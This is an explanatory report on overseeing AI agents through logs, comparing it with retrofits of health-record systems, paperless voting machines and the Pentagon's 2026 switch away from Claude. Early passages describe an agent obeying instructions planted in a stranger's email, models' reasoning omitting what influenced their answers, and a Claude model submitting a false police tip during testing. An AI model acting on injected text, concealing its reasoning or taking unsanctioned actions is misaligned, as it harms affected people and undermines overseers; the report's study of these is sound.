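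The "who asked" and "which permission" entries in a log help distinguish two kinds of failure. An agent reads text from strangers, and some of that text may contain instructions. If a landlord's email tells the agent to look up a tenant's pay and the agent does so, it has used a valid permission for a purpose nobody at the office approved. The permission entry would look normal, and only the source of the request would reveal the problem.

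The model's written reasoning is the part of the record an investigator will most want to rely on, but it is the least reliable. The model writes it before acting, and it may leave out what influenced the action. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) tested this by slipping hints into questions and examining the cases where the hint changed the model's answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning acknowledged the hint in 25% of those cases, and DeepSeek R1's did in 39%. Both models are old now, and newer ones may do better or worse, but an investigator should still treat the reasoning as a lead to follow up.

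The office can follow this up by running the case again with one thing changed. If the agent used last year's income because this year's total was missing, supplying a total for 2026 should change its behaviour. Models don't always respond the same way twice, so a single rerun proves little. If the agent picks the wrong year in 18 of 20 runs under the new instructions and in one of 20 under the old ones, the new instructions almost certainly caused the error. But the office can only run these tests if it has kept the email, the register's reply and both sets of instructions, and if the supplier still offers the same version of the model.

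The log should also show what people did with the agent's decision. Medicare is running a pilot called WISeR in six states, in which AI systems help decide whether to approve certain treatments in advance. Nonalgorithmic reports that the AI approved 62% of requests in Texas, and that the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed them. The figures come from records that the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, obtained through a lawsuit. If the clinicians left the AI's approvals alone, they overturned 22 of every 38 refusals, or 58%. If the records had contained only the final decisions, nobody outside the programme could have known how often clinicians thought the AI was wrong. This matters more because the suppliers' pay depends partly on savings from refusals.

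A log this detailed has drawbacks, though storage is probably the smallest. At 50 kilobytes per case, 1,000 cases a month would take up 50 megabytes, less than a short video. Screenshots take up far more. Some of the suppliers interviewed in 2012 expected storage to be a problem for hospitals, while one said it was easy to add. Privacy is a better reason to limit the log. If it contains every tenant's income, someone could steal or misuse it, and if it records every approval, managers can use it to monitor their clerks. The office could store the sensitive contents separately from the list of actions and let only a few people open them. This would slow investigations a little but still allow them.

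Someone who controls a system can always tamper with the logs it produces, so the office should keep a copy that neither the agent nor its supplier can change.

### What suppliers disclose and keep

It is hard to find out how many of today's agents produce records like this. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers 30 prominent agents and relies mostly on public documents. Twelve offered customers no way to monitor use, or only a notice when they reached a usage limit. For many of the agents sold to businesses, the documents didn't make clear whether a customer could see a step-by-step trace of each task. Some of those products may well have one, since companies don't publish everything they show paying customers. But an office comparing agents would have to ask each supplier, which it might not do if it were buying in a hurry.

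A customer's own software can record the requests it sends and the answers it gets, but if those records have gaps, the supplier's may not last long enough to fill them. In 2025, OpenAI by default kept what business customers sent through its programming interface for up to 30 days, to check for abuse, and some customers could arrange for it to keep nothing. Short retention protects the tenants whose details pass through the system, but an office relying on the supplier's copy would find it gone if a tenant complained after six weeks. Security breaches can also take weeks to discover, as in the Storm-0558 case, where hackers had been reading mail for about a month before anyone noticed.

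Suppliers also withhold most of the reasoning. OpenAI's interface returned at most a summary of it in 2025, although customers paid for the full text, and Anthropic's Claude 4 models did much the same. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model in 2024, it said it hid the full text partly to protect its competitive advantage and partly so that it could monitor reasoning it hadn't trained to look acceptable to users. The second reason has some merit, because a model that learns to write its reasoning for an audience may become harder to oversee. But the supplier can then examine evidence about an error that the customer can't. Even an office with a contractual right to see the text would need to ask before the supplier deleted it.

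### Europe's logging rules

The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, requires suppliers to design "high-risk" AI systems to record events automatically. Suppliers and the organisations that use the systems must keep the logs under their control for at least six months. The high-risk category includes systems that public authorities use to decide who qualifies for essential benefits, so the duties would probably apply to a European housing office's agent.

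The Act is much less specific about what the log must contain. It lists required fields only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. Those logs must include the start and end of each use, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who checked the result. Logs for other high-risk systems must be good enough to help find risks and monitor how the system works. Technical standards may add detail, but a supplier could plausibly argue that a log without the agent's permission or its reasoning satisfies the Act. Six months is also rather short for disputes about benefits, because a tenant who learns in month eight that she was entitled to support may find that nobody still has the evidence.

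These duties were supposed to apply from 2 August 2026. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses like this one, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as medical devices. Supporters of the delay argued that the technical standards weren't ready and that companies couldn't sensibly comply without those details. The opposite happened with health records, where the department met a ten-month deadline for its standards and left out much of RTI's advice on logs.

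However, the sixteen-month delay will let more systems qualify for the Act's lenient treatment of those already in use. As passed in 2024, the Act exempts most high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, and gives those intended for public authorities until August 2030 to comply. This spares users a sudden and expensive retrofit, but it also rewards a private landlord or insurer for installing an agent before the deadline and then avoiding major redesigns, including ones that would make the agent easier to oversee. The exemption is probably the feature of the Act most likely to lock in poor logs.

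### When nobody looks

In July 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which Anthropic published that October, describes this and other cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. The tip was marked as spam, so it did little harm. But Anthropic took about two months to detect and report it, a delay the police called "unacceptable", according to *Fortune*.

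Anthropic eventually identified the model, the website and what had happened, so some record of the action must have survived. The delay therefore looks more like a failure to examine records than to keep them, as in the hospitals that never searched their logs for fraud. State Department staff, by contrast, had set up their software to recognize abnormal entries, and they learned of the intrusion within about a month even though the hackers were trying to hide. An AI company could similarly have set an alarm for any form that a model submits to a government website during a test. Anthropic took the blunter measure of suspending live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

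A developer with its own safety researchers is also better able than most to notice such an action. A housing office has a few clerks, who will probably check the agent's log only when a tenant complains. A useful product for them would come with a few alarms already set, such as one for when the agent refuses far more applications than it did last month or sends a letter without a clerk's approval. Certification of health record systems tested whether a log existed, but hospitals then lacked the guides and training to use it.

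The police had no log of Claude's actions. The tip had come through a web form and looked like any other from the public. If the tip had carried an agent ID that the website recognised, the police could have seen at once that software had sent it and asked the company responsible for an explanation the same day.

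## Undoing the choice later: health records and voting machines

A buyer whose system turns out to be hard to oversee can add the missing part or replace the whole system. Adding the part, called a retrofit, leaves most of the data, training and connections in place. If the housing office's agent doesn't record what the payroll register returns, the supplier might be able to fix that with one update. Replacing the agent would mean building new connections and retraining the clerks.

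A repair can be quick and still incomplete. Microsoft extended its premium logs to federal agencies within months, but it couldn't recreate entries for the months before. A useful assessment of a repair therefore covers how long it took, what it cost and how much of the fault it removed. The time should be counted from the first subsidised purchases, because users live with the fault from then on, whether or not a law has addressed it.

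### Opening up health records

Congress passed the 21st Century Cures Act in December 2016, almost six years after the first health-record bonuses. The Act banned information blocking and required certified software to have an interface that other programs could use "without special effort".

ONC chose FHIR as the standard for that interface. A program with permission sends a web request, for example for one patient's current medicines. The record system replies with a list in a fixed format that identifies each medicine by a standard code. A developer can therefore write one program that works with several suppliers' record systems. The required interface is mainly for reading records, so an outside program can't rely on it to correct a mistake in them.

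The ban and the interface took effect slowly. Alston & Bird's *Information Blocking Enforcement Enters a New Phase* (2026) gives the dates of the main enforcement steps, which fit into the longer history like this:

| Step | Date | Years after 2011 |
|---|---|---|
| Congress bans information blocking | December 2016 | 5 |
| ONC publishes the detailed rule | May 2020 | 9 |
| The ban takes effect | April 2021 | 10 |
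| Suppliers must offer the FHIR interface | December 2022 | 11 |
| Suppliers can face fines | September 2023 | 12 |
| Hospitals and doctors can lose Medicare money | July 2024 | 13 |
| ONC sends its first notices to suppliers | February 2026 | 15 |

A usable standard interface arrived about twelve years after the first bonuses, and enforcement had barely begun after fifteen. Spencer Fane's *Information Blocking Enforcement on the Horizon* reports that Thomas Keane, the head of ONC, said in February 2026 that the government had not yet taken any enforcement action. By then, people had submitted well over a thousand complaints through ONC's portal.

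The notices are a mild first step. Keane (2026) told a Senate committee that ONC uses them to ask suppliers for information and explanations. A supplier can reply that it is following the rules. If ONC disagrees, it will work out a correction plan with the company and withdraw certification only if the company doesn't follow the plan, Healthcare Dive reports. The health department's inspector general can separately fine a supplier up to $1 million for each violation. Keane pointed out that the law doesn't define what counts as a single violation, so the total "could be quite large".

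Withdrawing certification is a powerful threat but awkward to carry out, because it would also hurt the supplier's customers. Hospitals and doctors need certified software to avoid cuts in their Medicare payments. David Gans and Marion Jenkins, writing for an association of medical-practice managers in 2019, listed this harm among the dangers of the new rules. The threat is hard to believe when the supplier's software serves more than half the country's hospital beds. Fines avoid most of this problem, and they could have come sooner.

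Some of the delay was useful. FHIR had no version with a stable core until the end of 2018, so requiring it in 2016 would have locked in an immature standard. But the government didn't need FHIR to stop suppliers from charging unreasonable fees or refusing connections outright, and it took almost seven years after the Cures Act to make fines for such conduct possible.

The rules are also still changing. In December 2025, ONC proposed to narrow some of the exceptions suppliers and hospitals can use to justify withholding records. Its October 2026 rule put off that decision (Vaidya, 2026, *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*). The EHR Association (2026), which represents suppliers, had raised concerns about the proposal and welcomed the delay.

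### What hospitals can exchange now

*Progress on Interoperability and Ongoing Improvements* (Patel, Richwine and colleagues, 2026) reports that 76% of hospitals could send, receive, find and integrate outside records in 2025, up from 70% two years earlier. Much of the growth since 2014 came through national networks. The share of hospitals that received records through one at least sometimes rose from 32% in 2018 to 74% in 2025.

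In 2025, however, 80% of hospitals still received some records by post or fax, slightly more than in 2018. About 70% could send usable records to most or all of the outside hospitals they wanted to reach, but fewer than a quarter could get them from most behavioural-health facilities. Medicare's bonuses had excluded psychiatric hospitals, so this gap partly reflects who was eligible for the original subsidy. It also gives some support to officials who said that providers had to adopt electronic records before they could exchange them.

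Exchange looks less complete to doctors. In a 2024 survey, only 13% of family physicians said that outside information on medicines often arrived automatically and was easy to find and reconcile with their own records. The figure rises to 45% when it includes those who said this happened only sometimes. A hospital can therefore count as fully connected while its doctors still spend time searching for a patient's dose.

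The government has also built a national framework, TEFCA, which opened in December 2023 and lets members of one exchange network request records from members of the others. Keane compares it to mobile-phone networks, whose customers can call one another whichever company they use. Fierce Healthcare's *500M records exchanged through TEFCA, federal health IT office boasts* reports that the total reached nearly 500 million records by February 2026, up 4,900% since January 2025, which implies that it was about 10 million then. The totals don't measure how many of those records anyone used. *ONC rolls out new TEFCA oversight efforts* (Olsen, 2026) reports that ONC awarded a new contract in June 2026 to oversee the framework's data-sharing rules.

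Suppliers' conduct seems to have improved before anyone faced a fine. ONC surveyed regional exchange organisations and asked which practices they had met at least sometimes:

| Exchanges reporting this by suppliers (%) | 2019 | 2023 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreasonable prices or fees | 81 | 60 | 59 |
| Artificial barriers | 65 | 49 | 40 |
| Restrictive contract terms | 51 | 43 | 30 |
| Refusal to exchange | 52 | 32 | 27 |

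Complaints about prices fell by 21 points before 2023 and then stopped falling, just as fines became possible. Perhaps suppliers changed what was easy to change when the ban took effect and kept the fees that earned them money. The sample is small (73 exchanges answered these questions in 2025). The ban, the FHIR interface and growing demand for exchange also all arrived in the same few years, so it is hard to tell which mattered most.

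The cost of the retrofit is also hard to establish. The government paid no new bonuses for it, so suppliers paid first and presumably recovered much of the money from their customers. According to Gans and Jenkins, about 680 certified products would need significant upgrades under the 2019 proposals. The two also expected suppliers to assign programmers to the new rules instead of making the software easier to use. Users had made the same complaint about the bonus years.

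The proposals would also make it cheaper to leave a supplier. A practice that switched could take all its patients' records with it, free of charge, in a form another computer could process. This would remove an important obstacle, but the practice would still have to retrain its staff and rebuild its other connections.

### Replacing the whole system: Veterans Affairs

The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which cares for more than 9 million veterans, shows how difficult a full replacement can be. Its old record system, VistA, is more than 30 years old, expensive to maintain and poor at exchanging records with outside providers. VA began trying to modernise it in 2001 and abandoned three attempts. In June 2017, it decided to buy the commercial system that the Defense Department was already installing, supplied by Cerner (now Oracle Health).

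Harris (2026), a director at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, described the rollout to Congress in *VA Electronic Health Record Modernization*. The first hospital, in Spokane, Washington, switched to the new system in October 2020. VA paused in 2021 to fix problems, moved four more sites in 2022, and halted again in April 2023 because clinicians and veterans said the system wasn't meeting their expectations. The one exception to that halt was a centre in North Chicago that VA runs jointly with the Defense Department, which switched in March 2024. Almost seven years after choosing the product, VA had installed it at six sites.

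Some of the problems harmed patients. In July 2022, VA's inspector general reported that when a clinician in Spokane sent an order, such as a referral to a specialist, to a destination the software didn't recognise, the software put it in an "unknown queue" without warning the clinician. More than 11,000 orders went there, and VA's reviewers identified 149 cases of patient harm. Cerner had not told users that the queue existed, so the hospital had a record of each lost order but no reason to look for it. A housing office would be in a similar position if it had an agent's log that nobody had connected to an alarm.

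The cost estimates also grew. In 2018, VA expected to spend about $16 billion over ten years. In 2022, the Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, estimated $49.8 billion, made up of $32.7 billion for 13 years of installation and $17.1 billion for 15 years of upkeep. The two totals aren't directly comparable because they cover different periods, but the installation estimate alone was about twice the 2018 total.

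By March 2025, VA had committed $13.84 billion, of which only $5.85 billion was for the record-system contract. The other 58% was for computer infrastructure, programme management and the work of VA's own health and technology staff. A government office comparing the prices of two AI agents could similarly misjudge their costs if it left out its own staff's time.

VA planned to switch 13 more sites in 2026, starting with four in Michigan in April. Government Executive (2025) reported that an Oracle Health executive told Congress 26 more were planned for 2027. VA wants to finish all of its roughly 170 sites by 2031. If it keeps to those plans, it will have about 125 sites left to switch from 2028 through 2031, or more than 30 a year.

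Harris reported in September 2026 that VA had still not provided an updated cost estimate and had not fully carried out 14 of GAO's 18 recommendations. One of these was to have independent testers check whether the system suits its users in practice. She also credited VA with some progress, noting that later sites had opened without critical or high-severity faults left over from testing and that VA had set targets for all nine of its performance measures.

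In 2023, VA stopped rolling out the new system, but it did not return the five hospitals already using it to VistA, the old system. It repaired the new system while they used it. Most other VA hospitals still had VistA, so the halt protected their patients from the same faults. Replacing a system site by site therefore lets the buyer stop partway, but the buyer has to keep paying for two systems, and the sites that have already switched may have no practical way back.

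This project is unusual in several ways. VA built VistA itself and let hospitals adapt it locally, so it is trying to standardise how its hospitals work while it replaces the software. As a federal agency, VA didn't qualify for the HITECH bonuses, and VistA predates them by decades. The case is therefore evidence about the cost of replacement, not about lock-in caused by a subsidy. VA also gave up a wider choice of products to keep soldiers' records in one system when they became veterans.

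Other organisations have done better than VA. The Defense Department finished installing the same product in March 2024, seven years after installing it at its first sites. The studies of Epic's growth found that ordinary hospitals change supplier fairly often, and they usually finish far sooner. VA's experience is close to a worst case, and a single office replacing one AI agent should find the change much easier.

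### Voting machines without a paper record

The closest parallel to a subsidised system with a missing log comes from elections. In the disputed 2000 presidential election, Florida officials argued over partly punched ballot cards. Congress responded in October 2002 with the Help America Vote Act (HAVA), which provided more than $3 billion to improve elections. States could get up to $4,000 for each voting district that replaced its punch-card or lever machines. They had to replace the machines by the November 2004 election, or by 2006 with a waiver, and return some of the money if they missed the deadline.

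Buyers had to choose before the new standards were ready. HAVA created a federal commission to write guidelines for voting machines, but its members took office only in December 2003 and adopted their first guidelines two years later.

Many counties bought touch-screen machines that stored votes only in electronic memory. The machines were appealing because they left no ambiguous marks to argue about and voters with disabilities could use them without help. HAVA required at least one accessible machine in every polling place, and touch screens were the most obvious way to meet that requirement.

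The Act also required "a permanent paper record with a manual audit capacity". A machine could satisfy this by printing its stored votes after the polls closed. But if the software had recorded a vote for the wrong candidate, the printout would repeat the error. The paper provides an independent check only if the voter sees it before casting the vote. The audit-log rule for certified health records had a similar gap.

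Computer scientists pointed out the problem while counties were still buying. In July 2003, researchers at Johns Hopkins and Rice universities published an analysis of software from Diebold, a leading supplier, and found that a voter with a homemade card could vote many times without detection. Counties also had better options. Nevada used touch screens with attached printers statewide in 2004, and many counties elsewhere already used paper ballots and optical scanners. Later purchases of machines without a paper record are a good example of an avoidable error in Liebowitz and Margolis's sense.

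In November 2004, voting machines in Carteret County, North Carolina, ran out of memory and lost 4,438 votes. The leading candidate for state agriculture commissioner was ahead by fewer than 2,300 votes, and officials had no way to recover the missing ones. In 2006, about 18,000 people who voted on touch screens in Sarasota County, Florida, recorded no choice in a congressional race that the winner took by 369 votes. Investigators found no fault in the machines, and many people blamed a confusing screen, but without paper records nobody could show what those voters had intended.

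The share of voters without a paper record rose until the mid-2000s and then fell:

| Election | Approximate share without a paper record |
|---|---|
| 2004 | 29% |
| 2006 | Up to 38% |
| 2016 | 20% |
| 2020 | 5–7% |
| 2024 | 2% |

The first two figures come from Election Data Services, a consultancy, and count registered voters in places that used electronic machines. Few of those machines had printers in 2004, but more did by 2006, so the second figure is an upper limit on the paperless share. The later figures are estimates of votes cast, from federal officials and the Brennan Center for Justice, a research institute at New York University. Two per cent of the 2024 vote is about 3 million ballots, most of them in Louisiana, the last state that still used paperless machines everywhere.

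### How the paper came back

Some places first tried attaching printers to their touch screens, which often worked badly. In Cuyahoga County, Ohio, reviewers of the May 2006 primary found that about a tenth of the printed records they examined were missing, blank, torn or unreadable. The county gave up its touch screens soon afterwards. Most places that restored paper eventually replaced the machines, usually with scanners that count ballots marked by hand.

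When states replaced their paperless machines depended heavily on politics and money. In 2007, the year after the Sarasota election, Florida passed a law to replace its machines and provided about $28 million for new equipment. Most of its voters had paper ballots by 2008. Maryland also passed a law in 2007, but it was still paying for its old machines and didn't replace them until 2016. Georgia, which had installed paperless machines in 2002, kept them until a federal judge barred the state from using them beyond 2019.

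Replacing the paperless machines cost much less than HAVA's original $3 billion. In 2017, the Brennan Center estimated that replacing all those still in use would cost between $130 million and $400 million. Georgia then signed a contract for about $107 million and South Carolina one for about $51 million, which suggests that the upper end was more realistic. Congress gave states $380 million for election security in 2018 and another $425 million for 2020. States could spend this money on new machines, but Congress didn't require the machines to produce a paper record. Pennsylvania borrowed $90 million to cover about 60% of its counties' costs, and the counties had to pay the rest.

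Congress never required the change to paper, although members introduced bills to do so from 2003 onwards. Local failures led some states to act early, and Russian interference in the 2016 election gave the others a reason that both parties could accept. Lawsuits also contributed, and the machines were wearing out. A county that bought machines in 2004 would have needed new ones by about 2019 anyway, so the lack of paper accounts for only part of the replacement cost. An AI agent's connections and permissions don't wear out as machines do, so an office may never reach a natural point at which to reconsider them.

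Restoring paper ballots let Georgia check an election result in a way it couldn't have two years earlier. In November 2020, officials counted about 5 million ballots by hand and confirmed the result of the state's presidential race, which had a margin of roughly 12,000 votes.

A paper record is less useful if voters don't check it. Georgia's new machines print a ballot that lists the voter's choices. When Georgia introduced them, the scanner counted a barcode that voters couldn't read, so they could check only the list. In 2020, researchers at the University of Michigan held a mock election with 241 people and had the machines change one choice on every printout. Only 40% of the participants looked over their printed ballots, and fewer than 7% told a poll worker about the error. Ballots marked by hand avoid this problem because voters make the record themselves.

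### Why voting machines were easier to replace

Arthur's model helps explain the difference between the cases. A county gains little from using the same voting machine as its neighbour, because the machines never exchange data. A hospital gains a good deal from using the same record system as nearby hospitals. Counties also use their machines only a few days a year and don't have to move old ballots into new machines, whereas a hospital has to keep treating patients while it transfers decades of records.

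Voting machines also have unusually motivated overseers, because the loser of a close election has lawyers and a strong reason to ask for a recount. The tenant who is wrongly refused also has a strong reason to complain, but much less power. An AI agent in the housing office would probably be harder to replace than a voting machine, because clerks use it every day and it depends on other systems. It should still be far easier to replace than VA's health records system.

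| | Interfaces of subsidised health records | VA's record system | Paperless voting machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| What changed | Suppliers added a standard interface, and Congress banned information blocking | VA is replacing its own system with a commercial one | States mostly replaced the machines, after some tried adding printers |
| Who paid | Suppliers first, then probably their customers | Federal taxpayers: $13.84 billion committed by March 2025 | States and counties, with federal help |
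| How long it took | About 12 years from the first bonuses to the interface, and 15 to the first notices | 30 years from the first attempt to the planned finish in 2031 | About 5 years in Florida, 17 in Georgia and more than 20 in Louisiana |
| What stayed unrepaired | High fees, continued use of fax and little actual enforcement | Most sites still waited for the new system in 2026, and VA had no updated cost estimate | About 2% of votes in 2024, and printed ballots that few voters check |

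## Replacing an AI supplier: the Pentagon's removal of Claude in 2026

In 2026 the Defense Department took a little over seven months to stop using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, which had become part of its daily intelligence work. By comparison, the department spent seven years rolling out its health-record system. The removal of Claude is the most direct test so far of whether a large organisation can change AI supplier after coming to depend on one.

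### How the department came to depend on Claude

In November 2024, Anthropic announced a partnership with Amazon and the data-analysis company Palantir to offer Claude to intelligence and defence agencies in a setting certified for classified information, according to Genbeta's *El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (2026). Air Force Times reported that Claude became the first AI model approved for the military's classified networks, and that Anthropic announced a $200 million defence contract in July 2025. In early March 2026, Anthropic was still the only AI company with models on those networks, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*.

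Claude was also built into Maven, Palantir's platform for intelligence analysis and weapons targeting. A source told CBS News that Claude was mainly used to summarise large numbers of intelligence reports and pick out patterns faster than an analyst could.

Emil Michael, the department's under secretary for research and engineering, said its leaders realized how dependent they were on Claude only after a raid in Venezuela in January 2026. Anthropic had asked Palantir whether the operation used Claude. Anthropic called the question routine, but Michael wondered what would happen if the model refused a request during the next operation, when the department had no other supplier. *Top Pentagon official recalls the ‘whoa moment’* (Ma, 2026) also reports his view that Claude had become "deeply embedded" because Anthropic's rivals were less aggressive about sending engineers to work alongside customers.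 Microsoft's consultants had given its security tools a similar advantage.

### An order with three deadlines

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for "all lawful purposes", but Anthropic insisted on ruling out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February, President Trump told federal agencies to stop using the company's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced that he would designate Anthropic a supply-chain risk. He gave the department six months to remove Claude.

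Anthropic sued, but neither of the main rulings required the department to keep the model. According to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), a judge in California struck down some of the government's measures in August but left the department free to choose another supplier. An appeals court in Washington upheld the designation in September (Reuters, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*, 2026).

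On 5 October, an official told the BBC that the department had stopped using Anthropic's products. Press reports called this more than a month late, which is true of Hegseth's original date. But the department had twice moved the deadline, as Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026) shows:

| Deadline | Source of the deadline | Days from deadline to 5 October |
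|---|---|---|
| 27 August | Hegseth's announcement of 27 February | 39 |
| 2 September | Memo of 6 March, allowing 180 days | 33 |
| 29 September | Memo of 2 April, allowing 180 days again | 6 |

The department may even have met the last deadline, since the official's statement, as Genbeta quotes it, doesn't give the day use ended.

Passing the order down took much of the 180 days. The Air Force issued its own version, less than a page long, 49 days after the April memo. Its research laboratory formally notified contractors another 49 days later, when more than half of the 180 days had passed, although some contractors had already heard about the order. The notice gave them until 1 August to find every use of Anthropic's products in their systems and until 1 September to remove them.

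### What people predicted and what happened

In March, many people who knew the systems expected the removal to go badly. Staff and contractors told Air Force Times that Claude was better than the alternatives and that some users were deliberately slow to replace it. The chief information officer of one federal agency planned to drag out the process, betting on a settlement before the deadline. Joe Saunders, who runs the government contractor RunSafe Security, said certifying a replacement system could take 12 to 18 months. Even the department's AI chief, Cameron Stanley, said it would take more than a month just to begin moving operations in Iran off Claude, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon Moving to Replace Anthropic Amid AI Feud, Official Says* (2026).

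The resistance didn't stop the change. One official said staff were complying because "no one wants to end their career over this". On 10 September, Michael told reporters that about 90% of the work had moved and that the rest would follow by the end of the month (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). He didn't explain what the 90% measured. If it was a share of systems, the remaining 10% could have included some of the most heavily used ones.

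The 12-to-18-month forecast was too long for the removal as a whole, probably in part because rivals were nearly ready to replace Claude. OpenAI announced its own deal for classified networks within hours of the blacklisting, and the department also brought xAI into classified work. Saunders was also describing the replacement of a whole system, whereas much of the software around Claude stayed in place, so reviewers may have had less to examine. They may also have examined it less carefully because the secretary wanted the job done. An office would want to know which of these explanations is right before trying to match the Pentagon's speed.

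Officials and other insiders disagree about whether Maven, the most important single system, has stopped using Claude. Michael said in September that all of Maven's work had moved "months ago". But according to Genbeta, former officials and contractors told the BBC that Claude was still in Maven in late September, and that the military was using it for research, analysis and operations against Iran. *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (Tech Times, 2026) reports that in early June the department was still testing possible replacements from OpenAI, Google and xAI across its classified systems. Maven is therefore unlikely to have finished moving much before the summer.

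Both accounts could be partly true. Palantir might have switched most users to another model while a few older workflows still sent requests to Claude. Michael, who had led the negotiations with Anthropic, had good reason to present the change as nearly complete. Most of the BBC's sources were anonymous, and the former officials among them may not have had recent first-hand knowledge. A dated count of the requests that Maven sent to each model would settle the matter. Without one, the evidence supports the claim that the department finished in about seven months, but not that its hardest system moved early.

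There may also have been exceptions. The March memo allowed exemptions for critical work where "no viable alternative exists". *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) quotes a contracts lawyer who expected a flurry of requests for exemptions. In April, two sources told Axios that the National Security Agency, which is part of the department, was using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's most powerful model. Reuters couldn't immediately verify this. The official's general statement in October might not cover an agency with an exemption.

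Opinions of the replacements varied. Michael said that military users of Maven liked newer versions of ChatGPT much better than Claude and found xAI's Grok faster than either. In March, a contractor had complained that Grok often gave inconsistent answers to the same question. Both may have been right, because models improve a good deal in six months.

### The easy layer and the hard ones

The model was the easiest to change of the layers a customer can depend on. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that removing one model and installing another was simple (*How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*). Palantir's AI platform relies on other companies' models, which it plugs into its own workflows (Fortune, 2026). In outline, such software gathers the reports an analyst has asked about, adds a prompt (written instructions for the model), sends everything to the model and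 displays the reply. Changing the model means sending the same material to a different one.

Prompts and workflows built for one model may not work the same way with another. Two people familiar with Maven told Air Force Times that many of its prompts and workflows had been made with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. One of them said Palantir would have to rebuild parts of its software. Suppose 95% of prompts work equally well with a new model, and a workflow uses ten prompts in a row. If prompts fail independently, the chance that all ten still work is 0.95^10, or about 60%. About four in ten such workflows would then need repair, and someone would have to test all of them to find out which.

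Custom agents were even harder to replace. Developers said that if they moved to another supplier, they would lose the agents they had built to search large amounts of data. Some staff went back to searching by hand in Excel. An organisation that loses an agent this way also loses whatever its staff had worked out about how to search the data, unless they wrote it down in a form another agent can use.

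The replacement model also needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a Georgetown University researcher who used to work at the Pentagon, called software changes there "excruciating" and said that even installing Microsoft Office took months. But the department decides what its own networks may run, so its leaders could make approvals a priority. A hospital or city that needs another body's approval can't set that body's priorities.

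Kahn was more worried about people's habits. Users learn by trial and error which of a model's answers need checking. When the model changes, they may keep checking for the old mistakes while the new model makes different ones. In the housing office, clerks might have learned to check which year's income their agent used. If its successor gets the year right but miscounts the people in a household, the clerks could approve wrong decisions for weeks while thinking they were being careful. So changing supplier can weaken oversight for a while, even if the new model makes fewer errors overall.

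Finding where Claude was used was difficult. Software companies often build on one another's products, so a contractor may not know that a program it uses sends requests to Claude. The department relied on contractors to look for it and report what they found through an online form. Contractors also couldn't easily be sure that their software contained no open-source code from Anthropic. A very strict reading of the order might have covered the Model Context Protocol too, since it began as an Anthropic project. Offices have a practical reason to log the model behind every action, because they could then list the affected systems in an afternoon instead of asking every supplier and trusting the answers.

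Smaller companies moved faster, at least at first. Capital Brief's *Defence tech companies drop Claude after Pentagon blacklists Anthropic* reports that within days of Hegseth's announcement, ten defence companies backed by the investment firm J2 Ventures had stopped using Claude for defence work and begun replacing it. They had contracts to protect, and a small company has fewer systems to search. But stopping is quicker than replacing, and the investor's account doesn't show how long it took the companies to work as well as they had before.

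### Why other customers may find it harder

Few customers have the Pentagon's power over suppliers. Hegseth could tell contractors to drop a product or lose defence work, and Palantir had a strong financial reason to rebuild its software because its Maven-related contracts were potentially worth more than $1 billion. If a housing office asked its supplier to remove a model, the supplier might not offer the product with a different one.

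The department also had alternatives. Before the order, an official told Axios that competing models were "just behind" Claude, which was a reason not to switch abruptly but also meant that the department could switch. If the dispute had come in early 2025, when the other models were much further from running on classified networks, the department might have had no substitute for Claude. Michael called it a mistake to have relied on one model, whoever made it, and said he wanted several suppliers on identical terms.

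Most of the work was also fairly easy to move. Kahn said the department used Claude more like a chatbot than an independent agent, and that it was not connected to anything that could act in the physical world, such as a weapon. An analyst who loses a chatbot can still read the reports herself, though far more slowly. But when an office loses an agent that opens case files and sends decisions, it has to replace the agent's connections, permissions and approval steps before anyone gets an answer.

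The department was not yet using agents widely. In September an official complained to Vincent that GenAI.mil, its platform for unclassified work, had no programming interface, so he couldn't build agents on it or connect it to his inbox. He said that with Claude at home he could do four hours' work in 20 minutes. His complaint suggests that the department changed supplier before it had many agents to rebuild, though it doesn't show that removing Claude caused the gap between his tools at work and at home. The same order could be much more disruptive in 2030 if the department relies on many more agents by then.

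The department changed supplier because it objected to limits that Anthropic wanted to place on its use of Claude, not to get better oversight. Michael described the benefits as choice, speed and quality, and didn't mention better logs or monitoring. A new model can also run inside software that keeps the same poor records. The episode is good evidence that the "replace" part of oversight can work under pressure, but it doesn't show whether people can see, understand or correct what an AI system did.

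The seven-month figure also doesn't measure the cost of switching, and Hegseth put an exceptionally high value on leaving Claude. An ordinary manager who stood to gain only modestly better logging might decide that rebuilding workflows costs too much and stay with the current supplier.

The department bought Claude under an ordinary contract, not at one of OneGov's nominal prices, so its experience is evidence of lock-in but doesn't show whether a subsidy makes lock-in worse. Heavy use, engineers on site and a lack of approved rivals were enough to make the department dependent on Claude in less than two years. A subsidy might have drawn in many more small users, each with a few agents and nobody to rebuild them. Those users could have found it much harder to leave than the department, which could order its suppliers to do the work.
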